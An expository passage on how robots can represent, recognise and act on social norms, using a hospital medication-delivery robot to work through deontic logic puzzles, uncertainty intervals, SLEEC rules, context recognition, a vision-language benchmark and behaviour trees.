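Malle and colleagues use the three norms for the patient's room as examples but don't assign them values. They do give the 0.3 for efficiency, which they call a mild prescription. In the last record, the action is "enter the room" because the minus sign already means "not". If a programmer wrote "do not enter" next to −0.8, the double negative would forbid the robot to stay outside.

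Malle and colleagues include "Be efficient" as a norm, though it looks out of place among rules of courtesy, because the robot has to weigh speed against politeness on one scale. That scale could be units of reward, as in reinforcement learning, but the value of a polite announcement is harder to measure than saved time and energy, and it can change. If efficiency is a norm, ward staff can tell the robot how much speed matters compared with everything else. Efficiency also fits the definition of a norm reasonably well, since a nurse waiting for tablets does demand that the robot hurry.

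### The norm cube

Many records for one community form a table. Malle and colleagues picture it as a cube, with contexts along one edge, actions along another and demand strengths along the third. One slice of the cube contains all the norms for a single context, which is that context's norm set. If each action has only one strength in each context, a flat table with a number in each cell holds the same information:

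| Context | Answer | Announce yourself | Be quiet | Be efficient | Enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a patient's room | | | +0.4 | +0.3 | |
| In the room, delivering medication | | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | |
| In the room, patient asks a question | +0.6 | | +0.4 | +0.3 | |
| At the door during an examination | | | | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Most cells are empty, and Malle and colleagues have the robot treat an action without an entry as irrelevant to the context, which keeps the norm sets short. A zero means that the ward permits the action, whereas an empty cell may mean only that nobody mentioned it. A robot that treated every empty cell as permission could conclude that it may drive over the drip line.

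The table also repeats "be quiet" in three rows, because the norm for being in a patient's room still applies to someone delivering medication there. The third row therefore contains both "be quiet" and "answer", and the robot needs a way to choose between them. Whether a norm should always carry over from a general context to a more specific one depends on how the record connects the context to the action.

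### Chisholm's puzzle

One can write a norm as a conditional, C → D(A), which reads "if the context is C, then action A is obligatory" (or forbidden, or permitted). Sarathy and colleagues used this form in 2017. In 2019, Malle and colleagues suggested writing D(A, C) instead, which treats the obligation as a relation between an action and a context, because the conditional has awkward logical properties.

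The arrow stands for material implication, the "if" of classical logic, which is true whenever its if-part is false. So while the robot is in the corridor, the sentence "if I am in a patient's room, singing is obligatory" is true, as is every other sentence of the same form about a place where the robot is not.

A puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 reveals a more serious difficulty. It concerns contrary-to-duty norms, which apply once someone has violated another norm. In Chisholm's story, a man named Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a version with a broken promise and an apology, which is easy to adapt to the ward:

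| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot ought to knock. | O k |
| It ought to be that if the robot knocks, it does not apologise. | O(k → ¬a) |
| If the robot does not knock, it ought to apologise. | ¬k → O a |
| The robot does not knock. | ¬k |

In the formulas, O means "it ought to be that", ¬ means "not", k stands for knocking, and a stands for apologising. The four sentences are obviously compatible, and none follows from the others.

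McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, show that four harmless sentences of this kind produce a contradiction in Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known system of deontic logic. O k and O(k → ¬a) imply that the robot ought not to apologise, while ¬k and ¬k → O a imply that it ought to. The logic has an axiom by which nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

Moving the O does not help. If we write the apology norm as O(¬k → a), it follows from O k alone. So does O(¬k → b) for any b, even an undesirable one such as the robot running over the patient's slippers. If we write the second sentence as k → O ¬a, it follows from the fact that the robot did not knock. In both cases, a norm that the ward had to teach the robot follows logically from another statement.

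### Obligation as a relation

Dyadic deontic logic avoids this by building the condition into the obligation. O(a/¬k) reads "the robot ought to apologise, given that it has not knocked". McNamara and Prakken trace one account of such obligations to Hansson and Lewis. It ranks possible situations from better to worse, and O(a/¬k) is true if the robot apologises in all the best situations in which it has not knocked. This is consistent with the robot knocking, and having nothing to apologise for, in the best situations overall. Norms about patients' rooms are also no longer all true just because the robot is in the corridor.

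The relational form also allows exceptions. With the material conditional, "if in a patient's room, be quiet" implies "if in a patient's room and the room is on fire, be quiet". Dyadic logics usually reject this inference. In McNamara and Prakken's example, you should let me use your salt shaker if I ask, but not if I ask and you know it contains poison. In the norm cube, software should therefore copy "be quiet" into a more specific context only as a default that a person or a later record can change.

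On Hansson and Lewis's account, however, O(a/¬k) and the fact ¬k do not together imply that the robot ought to apologise. Logicians call this missing step factual detachment. A robot needs it, because a conditional obligation is useless if it never becomes an instruction. Another step, deontic detachment, derives one obligation from others, and it produced "the robot ought not to apologise" in the puzzle. If we allow both steps without restriction, the contradiction returns.

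Norm records suggest a practical way to avoid this problem. If the robot only compares the context field of each record with the current facts and retrieves the records that match, it uses only factual detachment. After entering without knocking, it retrieves the record for "entered without knocking" and apologises, without reasoning about what would follow if it had knocked. However, it can no longer work out future duties from present ones. To learn that it will have to announce itself in room 12, it has to predict that it will be delivering medication there and look up the norms for that predicted context.

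A robot could also handle the puzzle by tracking time. The duty to knock would hold until it is too late to knock, and the duty to apologise would begin only then. This works for knocking, but not for norms such as "do not speak in the room at night, but if you speak, speak softly", because the robot speaks and lowers its voice at the same moment. This example is a milder version of the "gentle murderer" puzzle, in which Smith ought not to kill his mother but, if he does, ought to kill her gently. Since killing her gently is still killing her, it follows in Standard Deontic Logic that he ought to kill her. McNamara and Prakken point out that solutions based on time fail for this puzzle.

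### Violations and exceptions

Researchers still propose new solutions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) represents norms as default rules and requires the resulting obligations to be consistent with the facts, so a secondary obligation can hold even when someone has violated the primary one. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming, and treats norms as constraints that can be preempted.

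The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to an earlier approach of this family, in which conclusions hold only in the absence of contrary information. If the man in its example breaks his promise, he has *violated* the duty to keep it, but nothing has cancelled or overridden that duty. The same worry may apply to preempted constraints. On the ward, if the patient calls for help and the robot rushes in without knocking, most people would say that the emergency suspended the norm. If the robot forgot to knock, the norm was still in force, so there is something to apologise for. The robot therefore has to keep the record for knocking in memory, unchanged, after it has broken the norm.

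### Uncertainty intervals

The robot can also be wrong about which norms a community has. In 2017 Sarathy and colleagues added an interval [α, β] to each norm to express how well the evidence supports it. Two of their examples for a library are:

- [0.9, 1] :: in the library ⇒ yelling is forbidden
- [0.3, 0.6] :: in the library ⇒ talking is forbidden

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining uncertain evidence. The lower number, called belief, is the support for the norm. The upper number, called plausibility, is 1 minus the support against it. An agent that knows nothing starts with [0, 1], whereas an ordinary probability would require a single number. The interval shows how certain the agent is that a norm holds, not how strong the norm is, so an agent can be almost certain of a weak norm, such as one against whispering in a library.

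The learning algorithm works on one "norm frame" at a time, meaning a set of norms with the same context and the same type, such as all the permissions for the library. It treats each person's answers as a string of ones and zeros. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, set out the mathematics in more detail. After each new answer, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the old values and the values that the answer supports:

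```
new belief       = p1 × old belief       + p2 × belief given the answer
new plausibility = p1 × old plausibility + p2 × plausibility given the answer
```

The weights p1 and p2 add up to 1. For a clear "yes", both values given the answer are 1, and for a clear "no" both are 0. Suppose the hospital robot wants to know whether it may wait in the nurses' station, and uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It asks three nurses:

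| Answer | Belief | Plausibility | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| no | 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | 0.64 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.33 | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 | 0.51 |

The interval shifts up or down with the answers, but each answer narrows it by the same factor whether or not the nurse agrees with her colleagues. With constant weights, the width therefore measures how many people have answered, not how far they agree. Later answers also count for more than earlier ones, which helps if the ward's customs change but makes the result depend on whom the robot asked last.

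### How Sarathy and colleagues tested the format

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on the yes-or-no judgements of 30 participants from the norm-detection experiment, using six actions for the library and six for the jogging path. Four actions (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same in both, so the algorithm had to learn that running is allowed on the path but not in the library. As it processed more participants' answers, the intervals narrowed and moved towards the actual share of people who said "yes" in each context.

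This is a modest test because the algorithm received the answers used to calculate the shares, though not the shares themselves. The result mainly shows that it can summarise judgements without mixing up two contexts. The test covered only permissions, and the input was what people said was allowed, whereas a robot watching a library has to infer this from behaviour.

The companion paper made the task harder by simulating two agents that move from a library into a boardroom. One always knows where it is, and the other is unsure near the threshold. For the first agent, the ten intervals learned from data are all between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, even though the share of participants who allowed the action ranges from 32% to 100%. Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among the participants, but the nearly constant width fits the arithmetic above better.

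Of the participants, 42% said that talking is allowed in the library. The reliable agent's final interval, [0.27, 0.64], contains that figure, but the final interval of the agent that identified places unreliably, [0.57, 0.78], does not. The unreliable agent had counted some of the answers about the boardroom, where everyone said talking was allowed, as evidence about the library. The extra answers also made its interval narrower. A robot that misjudges its context can therefore become more confident while becoming less accurate.

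### Two scales for demand

The 2019 and 2020 papers by Malle and colleagues represent demand on different scales. The 2019 scale runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), while the 2020 scale runs from −1 to +1. Doubling an old value and subtracting 1 converts it to the new scale without losing information. The old values are easy to misinterpret, though. The ban on entering during an examination is −0.8 on the new scale but 0.1 on the old one, which a carelessly written program might treat as a very weak norm.

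The treatment of prevalence matters more. The 2019 paper describes a proposal to define prevalence as the uncertainty around the estimate of demand, so that one interval would cover both. That saves a field, but it merges situations that call for different behaviour. The interval is wide for the rule about wiping down the trolleys, which hardly anyone follows, and asking more people will not change anything. It is also wide if the robot has asked only two nurses, in which case it should ask more people.

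The 2020 paper keeps prevalence in its own field, so the trolley norm can have high demand and low prevalence. However, a single value such as +0.5 doesn't show whether it came from one nurse or a hundred. Malle and colleagues therefore allow intervals for both demand and prevalence. The record for announcing yourself might then have a demand between 0.4 and 0.6 and a prevalence between 0.5 and 0.9. This seems the best choice for a ward, where the robot starts with rough guesses, although each record needs four numbers instead of two.

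Neither version can represent a divided community. If half the staff demand silence at +0.8 and the other half do not care, the average is +0.4, the same as if everyone wanted it mildly. A designer who suspects such a split would have to store the two groups as separate communities.

### SLEEC rules

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules let nurses, lawyers and ethicists, who are unlikely to write rules as rows of numbers, write them as sentences. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts develop these rules using a method that Townsend and colleagues proposed in 2022. The experts start from general principles and a list of what the robot can do, draft a rule, check it for conflicts, and revise it until they find no more.

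The standard example comes from a nursing home. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. Every rule has the form "if a condition holds, do something, unless an exception holds, in which case do something else", with as many exceptions as necessary.

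To translate such rules into logic, one has to decide what "unless" means. It is tempting to read "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" as implying that she stays away if she is in Rome. But one can add "and if she is in Rome, she may still attend remotely" without contradicting oneself, so the implication is only something that listeners tend to assume. Troquard and colleagues therefore take "X unless Y" to mean just "if not Y, then X". The words "in which case Z" add "if Y, then Z". The curtain rule becomes:

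```
(asks AND dressed                      → open)
AND (asks AND undressed AND calm       → keep closed AND explain)
AND (asks AND undressed AND distressed → open)
```

Here "calm" means "not highly distressed". The translation lists every exception because it uses the classical "if". Once "if the user asks, open the curtains" is true, no further fact can create an exception to it, which is what caused the trouble with the room on fire.

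Working out whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This should rarely be a problem for the hospital robot. If it has sensed all the conditions, it only needs to find the branch that applies.

A ward might require a robot delivering medication to enter the room unless a doctor is examining the patient. In that case, the robot waits outside or, if the medication is urgent, knocks and asks the doctor. Each branch can become a norm record, with the conditions as its context and the instruction as its action. The rule doesn't specify demand, prevalence or community, so those values must come from elsewhere, such as a staff survey. Troquard and colleagues use separate, unconnected variables for "ought to open" and "ought not to open". If two rules required both, a solver would find no contradiction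 unless the programmer had added that the two exclude each other.

A contrary-to-duty norm, which applies after another norm has been violated, needs a separate SLEEC rule. If a single rule reads "knock before entering, unless you have already entered without knocking, in which case apologise", the duty to knock no longer applies once the robot has entered without knocking, so the robot has no violated norm to apologise for. Putting the apology in a second rule leaves the knocking rule unchanged.

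## Recognising the situation and calling up its norms

As Malle and colleagues noted in 2019, a robot with a rule of the form "if C, then A" still has to identify when C holds. For example, it cannot apply a norm about examinations unless it can tell that an examination is going on. They described two ways of getting from sensor data to norms. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* had already explored two models of how contexts activate norms.

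In the whole-context model, the robot collects features of the scene until one context is likely enough, then loads that context's norms. In the feature model, individual features activate norms without the robot deciding which context it is in. For example, a closed door activates the norm of knocking, and a sleeping patient activates the norm of being quiet. The robot relies on features that occur together in the world to activate the right set of norms.

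Nobody knows exactly how people recognise a situation and call up its norms. The experiments on how fast people recognise norms cannot answer this question, because each photograph they used showed a whole scene with all its features.

### When a doctor enters

Suppose the robot is in room 12, about to hand over the tablets, when a doctor comes in to examine the patient. The staff expect the robot to stop and wait outside.

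Under the whole-context model, the robot has to notice that "delivery" has become "examination". Malle and colleagues think it implausible that a context is a long list of conditions that must all hold, and suggest an overall estimate of likelihood instead. Some invented figures show how this could work. If one in ten of the robot's visits coincides with an examination, the odds start at 1 to 9. A doctor is present at every examination but at only a tenth of the other visits, so the sight of one multiplies the odds by ten and makes an examination about 53% likely. If doctors draw the curtain in 80% of examinations, and the curtain is drawn in 20% of other visits, a drawn curtain raises the estimate to 82%. (This treats the two clues as independent within each context.)

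If this doctor leaves the curtain open, the estimate drops to 22%. A robot that switches norm sets only at 70% or above would continue the handover during the examination. Because one wrong classification affects the whole set, the robot would apply the delivery norms and none of the examination norms.

Under the feature model, the doctor's arrival adds one norm, such as "give way to the doctor", and leaves the others unchanged. The robot moves aside whatever happens to the curtain. But a doctor's presence alone should not trigger "leave the room", because the robot would then leave whenever a doctor stopped by to chat and would refuse to serve a doctor who was ill in bed. Under the feature model, the tablets in the tray would also keep "announce yourself" active, so the robot might speak during the examination.

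A designer can fix this by making "a doctor is examining the patient" a feature. But that feature is already a small context, which the robot has to recognise from several clues, as in the whole-context model. The two models therefore differ mainly in how much of the situation the robot must identify before it retrieves any norms. A mixture seems sensible for the ward. The place and the task could load a basic set of norms, and features such as a sleeping patient or an examination could then add or suspend norms.

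### How contexts multiply

Even a few options for each element of a context produce many contexts. A small ward might have six kinds of place, two times of day, four kinds of event, five combinations of people and three robot tasks. That gives 6 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 720 contexts, and distinguishing sleeping from waking patients doubles that to 1,440.

The feature model needs only 20 entries for the same elements, and one more for a sleeping patient. This saving holds only if no norm depends on a combination of features. Twenty features form up to 190 pairs, and the norm about examinations depends on at least a doctor, a patient and something the doctor is doing to the patient.

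Detecting relations also takes a lot of computation and time. A robot, a patient, a doctor, a visitor and a bed form 20 ordered pairs, and the robot could check each pair for many relations, such as "is touching" or "is talking to". Some relations are visible in a single image, while others take minutes to become clear. Malle and colleagues concluded that testing every possible relation would be too inefficient.

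### Narrowing the search

Their simplest remedy is to restrict where the robot works. A robot that works in a nursing home or clears cafeteria tables meets a limited number of contexts, and its designers can list reliable cues for each. The robot then looks for these cues and ignores the rest of the scene. In a post office, a single cue may be enough. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that, under one of its norms, changes its plan when an elderly customer arrives.

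Malle and colleagues also suggest that norms could help to identify the context. A few salient objects activate some norms, which make one context seem more likely than the others. The robot then looks for features that would confirm or refute this guess. It can also predict which other norms should apply and watch whether people follow them. For example, if the robot suspects an examination, seeing a visitor step out into the corridor supports that guess.

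This works best for norms that are specific to one context. On the ward, "be quiet" applies in so many contexts that its activation hardly narrows down which one the robot is in. A wrong guess may also reinforce itself if the robot attends only to features that fit it. Watching what people do is a better safeguard, because their behaviour does not depend on what the robot has inferred.

Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that what counts as a normative context might require negotiation, and that some relevant principles become accessible only through the agent's actions and interactions. For example, a doctor who takes a patient's pulse while chatting may or may not want the robot to leave. The robot could ask whether it should come back later, but neither activation model provides for asking.

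### Krishnamoorthy's context tree

*A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, is the most detailed attempt to organise contexts for quick retrieval. It describes each situation with propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for sequences and time limits. For instance, a conversation between a robot's owner and a guest is "the owner talks and then the guest talks, or the guest talks and then the owner talks".

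Formulas that occur in many scenarios become nodes of a decision tree. The human data come from an earlier study of how people in different cultures perceive domestic robots, and give each class of norm a priority from 1 to 7 in each scenario. The scenarios vary in 11 features. At each node, the learning algorithm chooses the question that makes the priorities within each branch as similar as possible. The end of each branch gives a predicted priority for every norm, and norms with a priority above a threshold become active.

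In the resulting tree, the presence of danger separates the scenarios best. If there is no danger, the robot next checks its goal and, if the goal is cleaning, how many people are present. If there is danger, it next checks its location. In private rooms it then checks for an emergency, and in places such as hallways it checks who is there, for example a child or an elderly person. This order keeps the robot from checking for food allergies in a bathroom.

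Higher nodes also store norms, so a robot that runs out of time or cannot see what it needs to can stop early. If the curtain hides the bed in room 12, the robot can use the norms for "a doctor is in the room" without knowing what the doctor is doing.

When a situation is missing from the data, the robot substitutes the most similar known feature. For example, a robot that has never seen a guest cooking applies the norms for an owner cooking. The similarity measure, SimRank, treats two people as alike if they appear in similar surroundings, but the same norms may not apply to both. Doctors and nurses appear in the same rooms with the same patients, yet the robot may have different obligations to them. Krishnamoorthy notes in the introduction that different norms can apply to a guest, a stranger and an owner in the same place.

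The tree saves computation by selecting a small planning problem for the robot to solve. Krishnamoorthy plans with Markov decision processes, models that list the possible states, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. If every norm is part of the state, computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. If each norm doubled the work, three norms would multiply it by eight and 20 norms by about a million. Krishnamoorthy therefore computes separate plans in advance for the combinations of norms that can be active together, and the robot retrieves the plan that fits its current context.

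On randomly generated problems, this was orders of magnitude faster than planning with all norms at once, and the plans earned only slightly less reward. The advantage disappears if all the norms interact. Searching the tree also took far less time and memory than searching a plain list of scenarios, though a plain list is a weak baseline. Krishnamoorthy knew of no earlier system to compare with.

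A robot that retrieves plans by context can get stuck in a loop. In room 12, it follows the examination norm and leaves. That norm no longer applies in the corridor, so the robot follows its delivery plan and goes back in. Krishnamoorthy's robot checks whether it is repeating the same state and action and, if so, switches to a plan that includes the norms of both places.

The thesis demonstrated the system in the video game Minecraft, in a kitchen with a stove fire and a child. If the child approached the fire, the robot led the child away before putting the fire out. Otherwise it dealt with the fire first. The experiments measured speed and memory use but did not test how well the predicted priorities matched people's judgements of new scenarios. Krishnamoorthy's method takes little computation to look up norms once the robot knows the facts, but the game supplied those facts as symbols,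 so the thesis leaves open how a robot would recognise a fire or a child from an image.

### Scene understanding since 2019

Machines had become good at classifying objects by 2019, but Malle and colleagues wrote that year that relations such as "this person in this role performs this action in this space" were "currently out of reach". By 2024, roboticists were also using language models for this task. In *SONAR*, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) combined a language model with older reasoning methods in an architecture meant to let robots recognise, act on and learn social norms.

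Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can now describe many everyday scenes, including who is doing what to whom. *NormAct*, the benchmark of unstated norms that Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, tests whether the models use this ability.

The benchmark contains 550 synthetic scenes, 50 for each of 11 tasks. The model receives a first-person view, a second image with each object numbered, and an ordinary goal. It chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as knocking on a door, speaking to someone or waiting. In every scene, at least one solution reaches the goal and respects the norm. Models are scored on the actions they choose and get no credit for describing polite behaviour.

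Each scene comes in three versions. In the road-crossing task, the instruction without a cue is to go to the trash bin across the road. The category cue adds "Please follow traffic rules", and the specific cue adds a reminder to use the crosswalk. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in all three versions, and gave Gemini three further kinds of help:

| Cue | Norm followed, all models | Norm and goal, all models | Goal reached, Gemini | Norm followed, Gemini | Norm and goal, Gemini |
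|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Norm category | 43.9% | 34.5% | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of relevant facts | – | – | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five retrieved general norms | – | – | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Cue generated from the image | – | – | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Without a cue, the three models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Gemini reached the goal most often but followed the norm slightly less often than the other two, which averaged about 26%.

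### Recognising a norm and being able to follow it

When told the specific rule, the models followed it 39 percentage points more often, in the same scenes and with the same actions available, so in many scenes where they had failed to comply, they evidently could have. Zhao and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label the main cause of each failure. The share of all trials labelled "norm inference", meaning that the planner did not identify the norm, fell from 47.3% without a cue to 12.5% with the specific rule.

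The models may still have seen what was in front of them. The labels for misperceiving the scene and mishandling a cue together cover only about 26% of trials without a cue. These labels are rough, since a human checker who could see the machine's label agreed with it in 81% of sampled cases. Still, they suggest that the 2019 judgement is out of date for simple scenes, and that the larger difficulty now is noticing that something visible matters.

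The comparison with Gemini supports this. A written description of the relevant facts, such as "several people are standing in line", raised compliance to 67.1%, almost as high as stating the rule did. Supplying five norms retrieved from a database of more than 150,000 barely helped. Gemini could probably already apply these norms once the relevant fact was pointed out. However, the retrieval result is hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the retrieved norms were relevant. Some descriptions also contained more than facts. The one for private rooms included an instruction to consider whether to enter.

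The models may instead have recognised the norm but not treated it as part of the task. "Please follow traffic rules" signals both that norms exist and that the user cares about them, so comparing the cue conditions cannot fully separate these effects. Asking the model afterwards which norms applied to the scene might help, because a model that can name the norm it broke did not fail for lack of knowledge.

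The gap also varies a great deal between tasks. These are the scores for all three models together:

| Task | Norm followed, no cue | Norm followed, category | Norm followed, specific rule | Norm and goal, specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 29.3% |
| Wait in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Avoid interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 42.7% |
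| Give way to someone | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Approach before talking | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Turn off the tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
| Return a shared object | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Wash used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.7% |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% | 47.3% |
| Respect belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Give priority to an elder | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% | 49.3% |

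Reminding the planner of the rule greatly improves compliance for private rooms, so recognition was the obstacle there. The reminder makes almost no difference at the crosswalk, so most of those failures must have another cause, perhaps that the planner has to choose a detour. The two tasks with no compliance, returning the mop and washing the dishes, have norms that apply after the goal is reached. The planners may have stopped once the floor was clean or the bread eaten. A hospital robot would need such norms as separate goals, or it would leave doors open after passing through them.

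With the specific cue, compliance with the rule against interrupting rises from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that satisfy both the norm and the goal falls from 56.0% to 42.7%. Some planners evidently avoided interrupting the conversation by never asking anyone for directions, just as a robot on the ward could avoid disturbing anyone by not delivering the tablets.

The last kind of help was NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 1,100 generated images. It writes a short cue for the planner based on the image and the goal. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and more than doubled Gemini's compliance. Because its training images covered the same 11 tasks, this is encouraging evidence for restricting a robot's domain but little evidence about unfamiliar norms. Its accuracy was 100% for giving priority to an elder but only 50% for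 conversations and 34% for queues, where the norm depends on how people relate to one another. Recognising such relations therefore remains a concern, at least for small models.

These results suggest that the hospital robot should ask a vision-language model narrow questions, such as whether anyone is examining the patient, rather than tell it to behave appropriately. The answers can serve as conditions in a behaviour tree. A wrong answer would still activate the wrong norm, and *NormAct* does not show how often that would happen in a real ward. Its scenes have no sensor noise and allow at most three rounds of planning, and the new images show the results of the planner's own actions. The benchmark also reports no human scores, so we cannot tell how many people would have gone into the open bedroom to fetch a friend's ball.

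### Other tests of norm recognition

*NormAct* cites several related benchmarks. EgoNormia (2025) tests models' understanding of physical and social norms, SocialNav-SUB (2025) tests how well vision-language models understand scenes in which a robot moves among people, and IS-Bench (2026) tests safety during household tasks.

All of these draw on knowledge that a model could have picked up in training. *NormGym* (2026) removes that advantage by making the norm arbitrary. A newcomer pursues its own goals among other agents and has to infer the norm from their behaviour and from public sanctions for violations. The benchmark then tests the newcomer in new situations, on familiar and unfamiliar layouts. This is closer to the position of a robot on a hospital ward where an arbitrary rule forbids leaving trolleys to the left of a door. General knowledge would not help the robot recognise that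 a trolley on the left matters.

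## Building norms into a behaviour tree

After a robot has recognised an examination and retrieved the norm about it, the norm still has to affect which action the robot selects. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?*, by Malle, Rosen, Chi and Ramesh, proposes behaviour trees as a promising way to do this. *Chi CV 2024* lists a workshop paper by the same four people called "Robots Capable of Norm-Appropriate Action (not Moral Agency)", so they apparently do not expect a behaviour tree to make a robot a moral agent.

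The trees below illustrate the idea for the hospital robot. They are not the designs of Malle and colleagues.

### From norm types to nodes

| Norm | Nodes | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | a fallback that checks whether the robot has done something and, if not, does it | "knocked?", then "knock" |
| Prohibition | a guard, rechecked at every tick, and something to do instead | "no examination?", then "wait by the door" |
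| Permission | an exception to a guard, or an optional branch | "doctor has called the robot in?" |
| Context | a condition above a norm set, which skips the set where it does not apply | "outside the room?", then the norms for the room |
| Contrary-to-duty norm | a fallback branch that runs after a violation | "knocked?", "apologised?", then "apologise" |

A prescription such as knocking becomes a required step, preceded by a check for whether the robot has already knocked, so that it does not knock again at every tick. Some prescriptions describe a state. "Be quiet" becomes the check "volume at night level?" followed by the action "lower the volume", placed to the left of anything that makes a noise. Other prescriptions arise unexpectedly, such as when a patient asks a question. The norm to answer creates a new goal, and the designer can give that goal its own subtree to the left of the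 delivery. The delivery then pauses until the robot has answered, which is fine in the corridor but awkward if the robot is holding out a cup of water.

A prohibition needs a guard under a sequence that rechecks it while the action runs, which is a ReactiveSequence in the BehaviorTree.CPP library. If the guard fails, the action halts and the robot stops where it is. The designer must also specify whether the robot should then wait, come back later or give the tablets to a nurse, because the norm "do not enter" doesn't include that instruction.

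A permitted action, such as chatting with visitors, can go in an optional branch whose failure does not matter, but the branch also needs a condition that gives the robot a reason to act, for example that a visitor has greeted it. Without that condition, the robot would chat whenever the tick reached the branch, as if chatting were obligatory. Including the condition fits the earlier proposal that permissions affirm goals the robot already has. A permission can also lift a prohibition, in which case it belongs next to the guard as an alternative condition that allows the action.

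To apply norms only in a certain context, such as a room, the designer needs a fallback of "outside the room?" and the room's norm set. The fallback succeeds if the robot is outside the room or has done what the norms require, so it works like the "if" of classical logic. A sequence of "in the room?" and the norm set would fail in the corridor and make the whole delivery fail. The classical "if" causes trouble in deontic logic, but not here, because the tree only passes the tick to the next node and draws no conclusions from a success.

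For a contrary-to-duty norm such as "knock, or else apologise", the apology should have its own branch, which runs inside the room and checks whether the robot knocked on its way in. A fallback with the children "knock" and "apologise" would match the wording of the norm, but the children of a fallback are alternative ways to reach the same result. If the knock failed for a technical reason, the robot would apologise in the corridor and drive in, and the parent node would receive the same success as if it had knocked.

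### The delivery tree with norms

The tree below adds these constructions to the earlier delivery tree. All its sequences and fallbacks start from their leftmost child at each tick.

```
Fallback: deliver medication
├─ Condition: patient has the medication?
└─ Sequence
   ├─ Fallback: have the medication
   │  ├─ Condition: medication in tray?
   │  └─ Action: collect from pharmacy
   ├─ Fallback: be at room 12
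   │  ├─ Condition: at the door or inside?
   │  └─ Action: drive to the door
   ├─ Fallback: keep out of examinations       [prohibition]
   │  ├─ Condition: no examination?
   │  ├─ Condition: called in by the doctor?   [permission]
   │  └─ Action: wait by the door
   ├─ Fallback: norms for the doorway          [context]
   │  ├─ Condition: inside the room?
   │  └─ Fallback: knock                       [prescription]
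   │     ├─ Condition: knocked?
   │     └─ Action: knock
   ├─ Fallback: norms for the room             [context]
   │  ├─ Condition: outside the room?
   │  └─ Sequence
   │     ├─ Fallback: make up for not knocking [contrary-to-duty]
   │     │  ├─ Condition: knocked?
   │     │  ├─ Condition: apologised?
   │     │  └─ Action: apologise
   │     └─ Fallback: announce yourself        [prescription]
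   │        ├─ Condition: announced?
   │        └─ Action: announce yourself
   ├─ Fallback: be at the bedside
   │  ├─ Condition: at the bedside?
   │  └─ Action: drive to the bedside
   └─ Action: hand over medication
```

Without norms, the behaviour tree for the same delivery needs ten nodes, including the check that the patient has the medication. With five norms and two contexts, it needs 32. The robot could break the knocking norm if a map error put it inside the room before it had registered the door, and the apology branch covers that case.

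### A doctor begins an examination

The robot is at the door with the tablets. It has knocked, and a doctor is chatting with the patient. At tick 1, the robot starts to drive in. When its front wheels are over the threshold but most of its body is still in the corridor, the doctor draws the curtain and begins an examination. The robot's perception software registers this before tick 2. The examination is still going on at tick 3, and it has ended by tick 4. (Many identical ticks would lie between these in reality.)

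| Node | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient has the medication? | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| medication in tray? | success | success | success | success |
| at the door or inside? | success | success | success | success |
| no examination? | success | failure | failure | success |
| called in by the doctor? | – | failure | failure | – |
| wait by the door | – | starts, running | running | halts |
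| inside the room? | failure | – | – | failure |
| knocked? | success | – | – | success |
| outside the room? | success | – | – | success |
| at the bedside? | failure | – | – | failure |
| drive to the bedside | starts, running | halts | – | starts, running |

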